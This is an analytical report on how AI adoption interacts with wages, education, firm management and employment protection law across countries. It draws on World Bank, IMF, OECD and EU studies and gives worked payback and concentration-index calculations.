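The bottleneck would matter less if people could use AI without a computer or broadband. The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues for "small AI". Some of these tools run on a phone without an internet connection. Others let people reach a large model in a distant data centre by voice call or text message.

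Models of a given capability have quickly become smaller. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could match it. Smaller models need less computing power and are cheaper to run.

Many people who don't have a computer do have a phone. In developing countries, 84% of adults have their own phone, but about a quarter of those phones are basic models without a browser, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?*. Voice and text services could reach people with basic phones, but not the 16% of adults who have no phone.

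Data can also cost too much. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, many households in low-income countries have to choose between a 5-gigabyte data package and spending on health care, education or clothing. An app that analyses photos of diseased leaves avoids most of this cost if it does the analysis on the phone itself.

The best examples of small AI help people whose work has little exposure in the ILO's index. Nuru, an app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did, so it could benefit farmers, whose occupation scores low. The ILO's count therefore leaves out some jobs that AI could help. The World Bank's argument mainly expands the group of people who could benefit, and does less to resolve the bottleneck for shop assistants and drivers.

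Some workers can't make good use of AI even when they have access to it. In Kenya, small business owners used an AI assistant on WhatsApp to get advice about stock, customers and marketing. The World Bank reports that the assistant benefited only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice.

Poor literacy is an even more basic limit. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, and about a third of rural schools lack regular electricity. A shopkeeper who can't read could use a voice service to ask simple questions, but would struggle to check a contract or accounts that AI had drafted.

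AI might also improve schooling. Rori is a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones. Pupils in Ghana who used it for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, at about $5 per pupil. If such results hold up in larger programmes, poor countries could improve some skills faster than they can train teachers. Pupils still need to read well enough to understand the messages, and most will not look for work for years.

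### Education as protection

Education matters to workers already in exposed jobs insofar as it helps them keep those jobs or find others. This report's best evidence on that question comes from the United States. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. According to eWeek's *Brookings Warns Clerical Work Faces AI Displacement Risk*, the index covers workers' savings, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, how densely populated their area is, and their chances of finding new work.

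Highly exposed workers generally scored well on this index. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million, or 71%, were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. A financial analyst, for example, is likely to have skills that other employers want, as well as savings.

Clerical workers are the main exception. Manning and Aguirre found that 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workforce they studied, work in highly exposed occupations and have little capacity to adapt. Most of them do clerical and administrative work. According to eWeek, 86% of the 6.1 million are women. An accounts clerk may thus be at high risk of losing her job and less likely than an exposed professional to find another one as good.

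The size of the vulnerable group is uncertain. Another version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, puts it at 3.3 million workers, or 2.5% of the workforce. In that version, 69% of highly exposed workers have above-median capacity to adapt, almost the same share as before. Both versions also find that clerical and administrative workers are the most vulnerable, so these two results are more reliable than the estimate of the group's size.

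The index is a prediction based on workers' characteristics, not on what happened to people after AI took over their work. It also combines education-related advantages with others, such as savings and location. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much a degree or a retraining course would improve a particular clerk's chances.

In China, however, the introduction of generative AI reduced job postings, with the largest effects on highly educated entry-level workers, according to the World Bank. These workers lacked experience, and the education that should help them adapt did not protect them from the fall in openings. Their degrees may still help them find other work, which data on postings don't measure.

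Education probably gives less protection in countries with fewer formal jobs, because a qualification is worth less where few employers need it. A clerk in Bamako may have more schooling and a richer family than most of her neighbours, but she has far fewer offices to apply to than an American clerk who learns to analyse data. The American index therefore can't simply be applied to Mali.

The World Bank reports that employers or learners themselves pay for most mid-career training, so a clerk who loses her job may also lose her main source of funding for new skills. Social insurance coverage is generally low in developing countries, and many people can't afford to study for months without pay. Two clerks with the same education and the same exposed job can therefore face very different losses, depending on whether their country supports them financially while they change occupation.

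## Wages and the speed of adoption

How soon a clerk needs such support depends on when her employer finds it worthwhile to give her work to AI. That depends heavily on her pay, because AI costs about the same in most countries, while a clerk can earn ten times as much in one country as in another.

### When AI costs less than the clerk

Suppose an AI system costs $6,000 a year and saves 30% of a clerk's time. In a country where a clerk costs her employer $50,000 a year, the system saves $15,000 of labour. In a country where she costs $5,000, it saves $1,500, and the employer would lose money by buying it. If the system's price fell to $1,000 a year, employers in both countries would save money by buying it.

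| | Cost of clerk | Labour saved | Net gain, AI at $6,000 | Net gain, AI at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | $50,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 |
| Poor country | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$4,500 | $500 |

The most an employer should pay for the system is:

break-even price = annual cost of the clerk × share of her time saved

Better AI therefore has the same effect as cheaper AI. If the system saved 60% of the clerk's time, the employer in the poor country could pay up to $3,000 for it and still break even. Low wages protect her job only while AI costs more than the break-even price, and that price rises as the models improve.

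Low wages can still delay adoption after this point. Suppose the AI costs $1,000 a year and connecting it to the firm's accounts costs another $2,000. The employer in the rich country recovers the $2,000 in under two months, but the one in the poor country needs four years. If local technicians can do the job for $200, the employer in the poor country recovers the money in about five months. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether firms in poor countries have to pay international prices for this kind of work.

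The running cost of AI may already be low enough for many of them. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper (Fan and Nguyen 2026), uses data from Anthropic on conversations with its AI model, Claude, including Claude's own estimates of how long people need for each task with and without AI. By these estimates, answering customers' questions with AI saves 0.29 hours per conversation. In a side calculation, Fan and Nguyen assume that Anthropic earns $0.34 per conversation from businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

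A clerk who costs $5,000 a year and works 2,080 hours costs $2.40 an hour, so 0.29 hours of her time is worth $0.70, about twice the price of the conversation. This comparison is crude because it sets an average price against the time saved on one task and leaves out set-up and error checking. But it suggests that the price of the model itself no longer does much to protect low-paid office workers.

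That price could also go up. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of adoption in the EU by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), suggests that the main providers of generative AI may be selling below cost to win market share.

### Ageing workforces and labour shortages

An employer who can't find a clerk at all has a stronger reason to automate, since the work would otherwise go undone. Research on industrial robots, an earlier form of automation, supports this. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing populations adopted more robots. They argued that ageing creates a shortage of the middle-aged workers who do much of the manual work in factories.

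Newer evidence on AI points partly the other way. Cette and colleagues compared the age of the workforce in 2019 with later AI adoption in 24 industries across 15 EU countries. Adoption was higher where a larger share of workers were aged 25 to 49, and lower where more were younger or older. Each extra percentage point in the share aged 25 to 49 was associated with roughly one percentage point more firms using at least three types of AI. The pattern was weaker in industries highly exposed to AI.

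The result for older workers is shakier than the one for the young. In the models that don't allow for differences in exposure between industries, the link between a large share of over-50s and low adoption is weak or indistinguishable from zero. Individuals show a clearer pattern. In Germany, people under 45 are much more likely to use generative AI than older people, according to Destatis' *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools* (2026). (Destatis is the German statistics office.)

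These findings don't necessarily contradict the finding on robots. Older staff may be slower to take up a new tool, while their employer plans to automate their work when they retire. Cette and colleagues had no measure of vacancies, so they couldn't test whether labor shortages speed up adoption.

Fan and Nguyen's data offer a hint that labour shortages speed up AI adoption. Across 86 countries, an unemployment rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with AI time savings worth 0.35% of GDP less, after controlling for income and other national characteristics. But the result is only marginally significant, and it disappears when they add 29 countries for which they had to use wage or employment data from similar countries. One might reasonably expect ageing countries such as Japan and Germany to automate office work sooner, but so far the evidence that ageing speeds up automation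 comes mainly from factories.

### People, workers and firms

The table separates three measures of AI adoption: people who use it for any purpose, workers who use it in their jobs, and firms that use it at all. The figures for firms in Germany and Finland come from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The other European figures are Eurostat's, as cited in *From Exposure to Adoption*.

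| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 74 using generative AI, Europe | 33% | |
| People aged 16 to 74 using it for work, Europe | 15% | |
| Firms using AI, EU | 20% | |
| People aged 16 to 74 using generative AI, Germany | 32% | 42% |
| Firms using AI, Germany | 26% | 37% |
| Firms using AI, Finland | 38% | 55% |

More than half of the Europeans who used generative AI in 2025 did not use it for work, so a country can have many users and little change in its offices. The figures for firms don't show how much each firm uses AI. A firm where one employee uses it counts the same as one that has reorganized its accounts department around it.

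Figures from different surveys are also hard to compare. The industry association Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) puts the share of German firms using AI at 57%, 20 percentage points above the official figure for the same year. That difference is larger than the 18-point gap between Germany and Finland in the official figures. It probably arises mostly because the surveys cover firms of different sizes and word their questions differently, so a ranking of countries is meaningful only within one survey.

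Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. In Finland, 83% of firms with at least 100 employees use it. The share of workers employed by firms that use AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. Suppose a country has 10 firms with 200 workers each and 90 firms with 20 each, and that 80% of the large firms and 50% of the small ones use AI. Then 53% of firms use AI and they employ 66% of workers, though most of those workers may never use it themselves.

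Data from AI companies cover more of the world but only their own products. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the highest total use of Claude. Populous countries tend to rank higher by total use, which helps to explain India's place. Differences in GDP per person account for much of the unevenness in use between countries. Use of Claude was becoming more similar across American states but not across countries.

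### Why similar jobs use AI at different rates

The widest comparison of use at work comes from face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, and the share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. *From Exposure to Adoption* compares their answers with a fixed exposure score for each occupation. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used AI, while nearly 25% did in the most exposed fifth.

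Exposure predicted AI use in all of the 35 countries except Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo and Romania. How much use rose with exposure varied by country. Where it rose steeply, programmers and lawyers used AI far more than cooks and cleaners did. In Romania and Portugal it barely rose, and even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Since the exposure scores are fixed, this may be partly because Romanians do different work under the same job titles.

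The slope is steepest in countries where many people spend nearly all their working time at a computer (correlation 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, it is steeper in those that train more of their workers and have more analytical jobs, while output per worker makes no further difference.

Wages may still drive adoption despite this last result, which seems to count against the idea because output per worker and wages usually rise together. Low wages may be one reason why firms in poorer countries bought fewer computers in the first place. Many workers also use chatbots on their own initiative, sometimes at no cost to the firm, so their use doesn't depend on their employer's calculation. The interviews are better evidence of why workers try AI than of why firms pay for it.

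Within the same occupation, workers with degrees, analytical tasks and a say in how their firm organises work were more likely to use AI when their jobs were exposed to it. Women were less likely to do so than men. The gap within occupations was 7.5 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of jobs, although a later survey cited in the study found much smaller differences by late 2025.

### What holds firms back

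Cette and colleagues used Eurostat's annual survey of firms, which asks about seven kinds of AI, from text analysis to autonomous robots. The share of firms using at least three kinds, averaged across countries and industries, rose from about 3% in 2021 to 15% in 2025. The share was above 20% in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, and below 10% in Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Italy and France.

The survey also covers firms' reasons for not using AI. Nearly a fifth said they lacked suitable data or expertise, had incompatible equipment, or saw no use for AI, reasons that Cette and colleagues call "mismatch". About 10% had legal, ethical or privacy concerns, and only 4% said that AI costs too much.

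The low figure for cost, 4%, fits the wage calculation, since European wages are high enough to make most AI products worth buying. Firms in Kenya might well answer differently. Even in Europe, the figure probably understates how much money matters, because a firm that lacks usable data would have to pay someone to organise it. Smaller European firms name high costs and skill shortages as obstacles to wider use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

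The main obstacle seems to have changed over time. Between 2021 and 2024, adoption was lower in industries where more firms had concerns about costs, law, ethics or privacy. In 2025, only mismatch was still clearly linked to low adoption. Cette and colleagues interpret this as a natural sequence in which firms first ask whether they are allowed to use AI and can afford it, and later whether they know how to use it. The causation could also run the other way, since a firm may notice its shortage of expertise only after it starts using AI.

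#### Management, size and data

Good management appears to matter most for AI adoption, and its importance appears to be growing. Cette and colleagues measure it by organisational capital, which is largely investment in managers' skills. An industry one standard deviation higher on this measure was 0.18 standard deviations higher on the use of at least three kinds of AI over the whole period, and 0.47 higher in 2025 alone. Industries with more computer specialists and more training also adopted more AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites research by Bick and colleagues that attributes most of the gap in AI use between American and European workers to differences in how firms manage their staff.

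*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in adopting AI in every country it covers. A big firm can spread the cost of connecting AI to its systems over hundreds of workers. But Cette and colleagues found that average firm size did not help predict adoption once they controlled for country and industry. A country with larger firms therefore doesn't necessarily adopt AI faster than its industries and other national characteristics would suggest.

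How much work a firm must do before AI is useful depends on the software it already has. Statistics Finland reports that 85% of firms in Finland use cloud services and 63% have a system that combines functions such as orders, stock and accounts. These firms can use AI on records they already keep. Fast internet and a company website had no clear link with AI adoption in Cette and colleagues' data, perhaps because most EU firms have had both for years.

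#### Governments and regulators

Governments can help supply the data. For example, a tax authority that requires electronic invoices makes every firm it covers produce records that software can read. But digital government isn't enough on its own. Estonia is famous for its online public services, yet fewer than 10% of its firms used three or more kinds of AI in 2025.

Regulation can slow adoption in industries that it doesn't directly cover. Where rules limit competition in energy, transport, telecommunications or professional services, the industries that buy most from these sectors use less AI. Cette and colleagues suggest that higher prices for electricity or legal advice give these industries less reason to invest. The link between these rules and AI use is no longer statistically significant when only the 2025 data are used. Their estimates for the regulation of digital markets are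 larger but less reliable, because the index they use varies little between countries. In industries with high staff turnover, strict dismissal rules are also associated with lower adoption.

Government support for research and development is weakly and positively linked to using several kinds of AI, but not to whether AI is used at all. This is weak evidence about national AI programmes, because many of them subsidise training or adoption rather than research. The World Bank advises developing countries to start by adapting existing tools to local languages and data rather than by building their own frontier models. This advice fits the evidence from Europe, where firms that don't use AI complain more about lacking skills and data than about the price.

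All these results are correlations. Well-run firms may adopt AI because of their managers, or because they have the customers and money that good management brings.

### Concentration among professionals

Even where AI reaches a country quickly, it may reach only a few occupations. Fan and Nguyen measured this with an AI concentration index, which compares the hours AI saves in each occupation with the occupation's place on the country's wage scale:

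index = (2 ÷ *μ*) × Σ *g* × (*R* − ½) × *e*

Here *g* is an occupation's share of all the hours saved, *e* is its share of employment, and *R* is its position on the wage scale, from 0 for the lowest-paid worker to 1 for the highest. The term *μ* is the sum of *g* × *e* over all occupations. The index is positive if the savings go mainly to well-paid occupations and negative if they go mainly to low-paid ones.

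Take three occupations of equal size, and suppose that kitchen staff get 10% of the saved hours, office staff 20% and programmers 70%. Their positions on the wage scale are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and *μ* is 1/3. The office staff are exactly in the middle, so they add nothing:

index = 6 × [0.1 × (−1/3) × 1/3 + 0 + 0.7 × 1/3 × 1/3] = 0.4

In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. High-income countries average between 0.4 and 0.5, while many developing countries are close to 1. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in developing economies almost all the value of AI use comes from a small group of professionals.

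#### How much of the gap is real

The high values partly reflect how few professionals these countries have. If only professionals used AI, the formula would reduce to 2 × (*R* − ½). In the United States, where professionals are 23% of workers and their position on the wage scale (*R*) is about 0.77, the index would be 0.53, only slightly above its actual value. In Tanzania, where fewer than 5% of workers are professionals, it would be close to 1. The difference between the two countries would therefore be about as large if only professionals used AI in both, so it reflects their occupational mix more than how far AI has spread beyond professional work.

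Gaps in the data probably exaggerate the concentration too. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds a country's figures for any task with too few conversations, and about 29% of the conversations in the country data have no task attached, mainly for this reason. In countries where few people use Claude, the data show only the most common tasks, many of which involve software. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every conversation with a known task fell into a single occupational group. The data also exclude China, other companies' chatbots and businesses that connect Claude to their own systems.

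#### Income, regulation and language

Richer countries have lower concentration. With other national characteristics held constant, a country with twice the income per person has an index about 0.07 lower. Concentration is also lower in countries whose laws and regulations the IMF rates as better prepared for AI. Income and legal preparedness are hard to separate because richer countries usually get better ratings.

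The index fell faster in countries where English is an official language, though language doesn't predict the level of the index. Fan and Nguyen think it fell faster there because the models have learned from more of these countries' laws, textbooks and business documents, but they didn't test that explanation directly. The effect is small, at about 0.004 per three months, but over ten years it would add up to 0.16, about a third of the present gap between Tanzania and the United States.

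The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. AI may be spreading to more occupations, or Claude may simply be gaining users who are not programmers.

Fan and Nguyen also valued the saved hours at local wages, which came to 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones. The percentages differ mainly because people in poorer countries use AI less. Low wages can't explain much of the difference, because they reduce GDP as well. The percentages depend on rough guesses about the number of AI conversations worldwide. Different guesses could more than double the percentages or cut them by over a third, but wouldn't change the ranking of the three groups.

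### From personal use to reorganised firms

AI has reached individuals faster than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly AI has spread. The first three figures measure arrival in lower-income countries, while the last measures website visits from middle-income countries, which have most of the world's people. ChatGPT could also spread quickly because the phones and networks it needs were already in place after decades of investment.

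Reorganising an accounts department around AI takes much longer than opening a chatbot. The firm has to connect AI to the ledger, decide which payments it may post without approval, and change the clerks' work. Surveys suggest that few firms have got this far. In Germany, nine out of ten firms told Bitkom they were only at the beginning with AI. Across the EU, 42% of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger ones use AI or software that helps to manage staff, but most of them call their use limited and experimental. Only 2% fully automate decisions, The Brussels Times reports.

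In interviews across 35 countries, people who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar workers to say that technology had removed some of their tasks. But people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to try AI. To get around this problem, *From Exposure to Adoption* compares whole occupations across countries with high and low adoption, and it finds no detectable effect on tasks. The study also cites Danish research in which 8% of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted it. Workers' own use of AI seems to change their work mainly when managers get involved.

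However, the interviews date from early 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. Agents can now carry out long tasks in a firm's systems, and the share of firms using AI grew by 11 percentage points in Germany and 17 in Finland in a single year. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, 2025) shows that businesses that build Claude into their software already use it to automate tasks, especially tasks that suit this kind of connection. Statistics on how many people use a chatbot don't capture any of this.

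Firms can reorganise quickly even in a country where few people use AI. A bank in Dar es Salaam could install an invoice-processing system in all its branches even if hardly any of its clerks had used a chatbot. In poor countries, a few banks, telecoms companies and ministries may provide a large share of the office jobs, so decisions by a handful of managers could matter more than the national rate of adoption.

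## Labour law and the cost of dismissal

A bank that automates its invoice processing saves on wages only once it employs fewer clerks. In some countries it can dismiss clerks the same day. In others it needs a reason a court will accept, and has to give months of notice, pay severance and perhaps ask a public agency for approval. These rules, together with those on temporary contracts, make up a country's employment protection. They affect how soon AI pays for itself and who loses work to it.

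### Eight months or forty

Suppose an AI system can do the whole job of a clerk who costs 15,000 a year. It costs 10,000 to install and almost nothing to run. The time it takes to pay for itself is:

payback time = (cost of installation + cost of dismissal) ÷ annual saving

If an employer can dismiss a clerk for free, a system that costs 10,000 and saves 15,000 a year recovers its cost in 10,000 ÷ 15,000 of a year, or 8 months. If dismissing her costs 40,000, the total cost rises to 50,000 and takes 40 months to recover. At that cost, a manager who expects the system to be out of date in three years would not buy it.

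A dismissal cost of 40,000 is 32 months of the clerk's salary, which is close to what large German companies pay. In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) collected 250 restructuring plans from large firms and put the staff-related cost at 31 months of average salary in Germany and 7 in the United States. Science|Business reports a figure of 38 months for France from their research. The table applies these costs to the example.

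| | Cost of dismissal, months of salary | Cost of dismissal | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dismissal cost | 0 | 0 | 8 months |
| United States | 7 | 8,750 | 15 months |
| Germany | 31 | 38,750 | 39 months |
| France | 38 | 47,500 | 46 months |

If replacing a worker with AI saves the employer the worker's full salary, each month of salary that the dismissal costs adds one month to the payback time. If running the AI cost a third of the salary, each month of salary in dismissal costs would add a month and a half.

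The legal minimum is usually far lower. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026) reports that an employee in an OECD country with four years' service gets, on average, 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months' severance pay. After 20 years' service, the averages are about 2.7 and 3.7 months. Large firms probably pay more because they negotiate packages above the minimum and have many long-serving staff. The 39-month figure therefore applies to a German corporation closing a department and is too high for a small firm dismissing its newest clerk.

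### How the OECD scores employment protection

The OECD scores the rules from 0, the least restrictive, to 6. For individual dismissals, four parts each count for a quarter of the score:

- the procedure before an employer can give notice
- the length of notice and the amount of severance pay
- the definition of unfair dismissal and what a court can order, such as compensation or reinstatement
- how easily workers can enforce the rules, for example how long they have to bring a claim

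Severance pay counts for slightly more than notice, because employees still produce something while they work out their notice. A separate score covers collective dismissals, based on the rules for dismissing 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. The overall index for permanent staff combines the two:

overall score = (5/7 × individual dismissals) + (2/7 × collective dismissals)

A country that scores 2.1 for individual dismissals and 2.8 for collective ones gets 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.

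On the 2025 index, the United States, the United Kingdom and the other English-speaking countries are all in the less strict half of the OECD. About two-thirds of EU countries with civil-law systems are in the stricter half. The next table gives some of the rules behind the scores, as Georgieff describes them.

| Country | Rules on dismissing permanent staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | No compulsory notice or severance pay after four years' service; no compulsory consultation before mass dismissals |
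| Denmark | Low score for individual dismissals; the worker has to prove that a dismissal was unfair |
| Germany | Consultation or authorisation even before a single dismissal for economic reasons; the employer bears at least part of the burden of proof |
| France | In the stricter half; public authorisation of mass dismissals, which makes later court challenges less likely |
| Netherlands | In the stricter half; the public employment service or a court has to approve each dismissal |
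| Türkiye | Six months' pay in notice and severance after four years' service |

A single index score gives an incomplete picture of protection against dismissal. The United States scores high on enforcement because workers there can have more than two years to bring a claim, compared with an OECD median of two months, but the longer time limit matters little to an employee with few grounds for a claim. The index also leaves out how long courts take and how easily workers can access them.

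Many governments made permanent staff easier to dismiss in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, but almost none did so between 2019 and 2025. Scores for the strictness of dismissal rules for permanent staff rose substantially in Austria, New Zealand and Portugal, and fell substantially only in Greece, which let courts award compensation on a fixed scale instead of reinstating workers. Many governments also tightened the rules on temporary work. Australia limited successive fixed-term contracts to two, lasting two years at most in total, and Mexico banned temporary agency work. Firms in much of the OECD therefore entered the period of rapid AI adoption with less freedom to use temporary staff than they had in 2019.

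### Fewer dismissals and fewer openings

An employer who finds dismissal too expensive may decide not to adopt AI at all. Workers whom AI could have replaced then keep their jobs, and the firm forgoes the saving.

The employer can also avoid severance pay by installing the AI and waiting for people to leave. Suppose a firm has 12 clerks, needs only 8 once it has AI, and loses 10% of its clerks each year to retirement and other jobs. If it hires no replacements, it gets down to 8 in just under four years. With 20% turnover, it takes less than two. But Georgieff notes that strict employment protection reduces voluntary departures as well as dismissals, so shrinking this way is slower in the countries where employers have most reason to try it.

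*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates how AI can reduce employment even when firms dismiss no one. Firms in the model start with 250 positions and can fill openings with AI workers at 70% of a human wage. AI leaves 12.2 fewer people in work than there would otherwise have been. With dismissals banned, the loss is still 5.0, because AI workers fill many of the openings. Allowing dismissals adds the other 7.2. Most dismissed workers in the model find another job, but they add to the competition for openings, where AI applies several times as often as people do. The proportions depend on the assumed wage for AI and on how firms screen applicants, so they are not a forecast for any country.

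When firms cut hiring instead of staff, the burden shifts to job seekers, many of them young, and to workers on temporary contracts. In every OECD country, employers can let a fixed-term contract run out with few or no restrictions. In about a quarter of these countries, they can use a series of very short contracts and end the relationship at almost any time, at almost no cost. Latvia and Mexico are in this group although they protect permanent staff fairly strictly, so a firm there has a strong reason to make all its job cuts among temporary clerks. Laws that make older workers harder to dismiss may also lead firms to dismiss younger colleagues instead, according to evidence cited by Georgieff.

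Spain has reduced its use of temporary contracts. From March 2022 it allowed them only for temporary needs, and the share of employees with permanent contracts rose from about 74% at the end of 2021 to 84% in early 2024. Even so, about 15% to 16% of employees in Spain, Italy and Portugal were still on temporary contracts in 2024, compared with 12% across the OECD's EU members.

### Stricter rules and less AI

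The most direct evidence on AI adoption comes from a paper by a European Commission economist, which the Commission published in April 2026. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026) combines the OECD's scores for collective dismissals with a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere. It compares firms while controlling for their size, exports, productivity, industry and difficulty in finding skilled staff.

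In *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, a Dutch summary of the results, Canton (2026) reports that a one-unit increase in the strictness measure goes with a 9.5 percentage point lower probability that a firm uses AI. For cloud computing, the difference is only 1.9 points and is not statistically significant. Canton's explanation is that AI changes who does what in a firm, so the employer has to retrain, move or dismiss people. Moving files to the cloud requires much less of this.

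That explanation does not fit his result for digital security well, because a firm can usually protect its network without reorganising other departments. Yet the result is −9.9 points, slightly larger in magnitude than the one for AI. Firms in countries with strict labour law may be slow to adopt some digital technologies for reasons that have little to do with dismissal.

The pattern by firm size fits better with the idea that strict dismissal rules discourage AI use. AI use rises with firm size everywhere, but more steeply in countries with less strict rules, and use among small firms differs much less between countries. Big companies have more staff to reorganise, and many countries' rules on collective dismissals apply only above a certain number of workers. Start-ups, which have hardly any existing jobs to rearrange, were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar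 firms.

Canton also built a model in which firms differ in productivity. More productive firms gain more from a new technology, so only firms above a productivity threshold adopt it. Restructuring costs raise the threshold. If these costs grow with the size of the workforce, even a very productive large company may do better to wait, while new firms adopt the technology. In the model, some adopters expand their workforce and others shrink it, so a law that slows adoption could prevent job gains at some firms as well as job losses at others.

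#### Comparing industries within countries

Canton's measure gives all firms in a country the same score, which makes it hard to separate the effect of dismissal rules from other national differences. Cette and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their study of AI adoption in the EU. They tested whether the gap in AI use between industries with high and low staff turnover differs in countries with strict dismissal rules. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affects all industries in a country equally, such as its culture or general prosperity.

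In high-turnover industries, strict employment protection is clearly linked to less use of three or more kinds of AI, but not clearly to whether firms use AI at all. Strict rules may therefore do little to stop a firm from trying a chatbot, but more to stop it from rebuilding its operations around AI, which is also more likely to eliminate jobs.

The comparison assumes that dismissal rules matter most where turnover is high. The reverse could be true, since a firm that loses a fifth of its staff every year can shrink without dismissing anyone. But the result also held when Cette and colleagues used labour's share of output instead of turnover, so it doesn't depend on that assumption alone.

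#### Robots in 19 countries

Research on robots suggests that strict dismissal protection can also encourage automation. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, studied 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. Overall, industries installed fewer robots where the law protected workers more strongly against dismissal, but this pattern weakened or reversed as industries used more machinery and equipment relative to labour.

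The proposed explanation is a bargaining problem called hold-up. Once a company has paid for an expensive plant, every idle day costs it money, so workers who are hard to dismiss can press for higher pay. Owners know this in advance, so they have a reason to buy robots, which can't bargain. The results hold only for rules that limit the employer's grounds for dismissal, not for those that only add procedural steps.

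It is unclear how far this applies to AI in offices. An accounts department has little machinery to leave idle, so hold-up should be a weaker motive there. But strict protection also makes each new permanent employee a bigger commitment. A growing firm might keep all its current clerks and give the extra work to AI, in which case the law would protect existing jobs but encourage the firm to automate future ones.

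### The case for job security

Trade unions reject the claim that weaker protection would bring more AI. *Employment Protection Works*, published in May 2026 by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), argues that people who expect to stay in a job are more willing to learn skills useful only there, and that their employers are more willing to pay for the training. New technology often depends on such experience. A clerk who knows which suppliers always send the wrong reference number can help to set up an invoice system, but has little reason to do so if she will lose her job as a result.

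Some of the OECD's evidence supports this argument. Georgieff cites studies in which stricter protection for older workers led firms to train them more, while widespread temporary work reduced training. In Sweden, workers given longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next job, partly because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Cette and colleagues found more AI in industries that train their staff. Job security could therefore speed up AI adoption by encouraging training, even while it slows adoption by making dismissal expensive.

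TUAC is less convincing on AI itself. It attributes the American lead in AI investment to venture capital, universities and public research funding, and points out that countries with very different dismissal laws have similarly low investment. This may well explain why most companies that build AI models are in the United States, but it doesn't answer Canton's finding, which concerns ordinary firms that use AI.

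Both sides can also draw on Italy's 2015 reform, which weakened protection in firms with more than 15 employees. According to an OECD study that TUAC cites, productivity in these firms rose by an average of 1% a year over the next five years, while the share of income going to labour fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC stresses that the gains went to employers rather than workers. But critics of strict protection would predict the rise in productivity.

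Denmark combines fairly easy dismissal with extensive social insurance and help in finding work, a system known as flexicurity. This makes restructuring cheap for firms without leaving workers to bear the cost alone. Canton notes that Denmark, and to a lesser extent Sweden, have both low restructuring costs and high use of technologies that require reorganisation. In the payback formula, flexicurity lowers the employer's cost of dismissal, because taxpayers cover part of what a German company would pay itself, but it does less to help workers keep their current jobs.

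### What comparisons between countries can't show

Countries with strict dismissal rules differ from others in many ways. Restructuring costs are much higher in southern Europe than in northern Europe, but weak management or a shortage of digital skills may also be a greater obstacle there. Canton controls for some of these differences but cannot control for all of them.

When every firm in a country has the same score for dismissal law, a survey of 15,000 firms effectively compares a few dozen countries at most, and a handful of unusual ones could determine the result. With a single year of data, nobody can check whether AI use changed after the law did. Even if strict rules do reduce AI adoption, we still wouldn't know how many jobs they save.

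Reforms offer a better test of whether dismissal rules affect AI adoption. In 2021, Greece relaxed its rules and Austria lengthened the notice period for manual workers, so researchers could track AI use in affected and unaffected firms. In Italy, they could compare firms just above and just below the 15-employee threshold in the dismissal rules. Studies of this kind from before generative AI generally found that strict dismissal rules slowed productivity growth within firms, which makes an effect on AI adoption more plausible.

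### Works councils and collective bargaining

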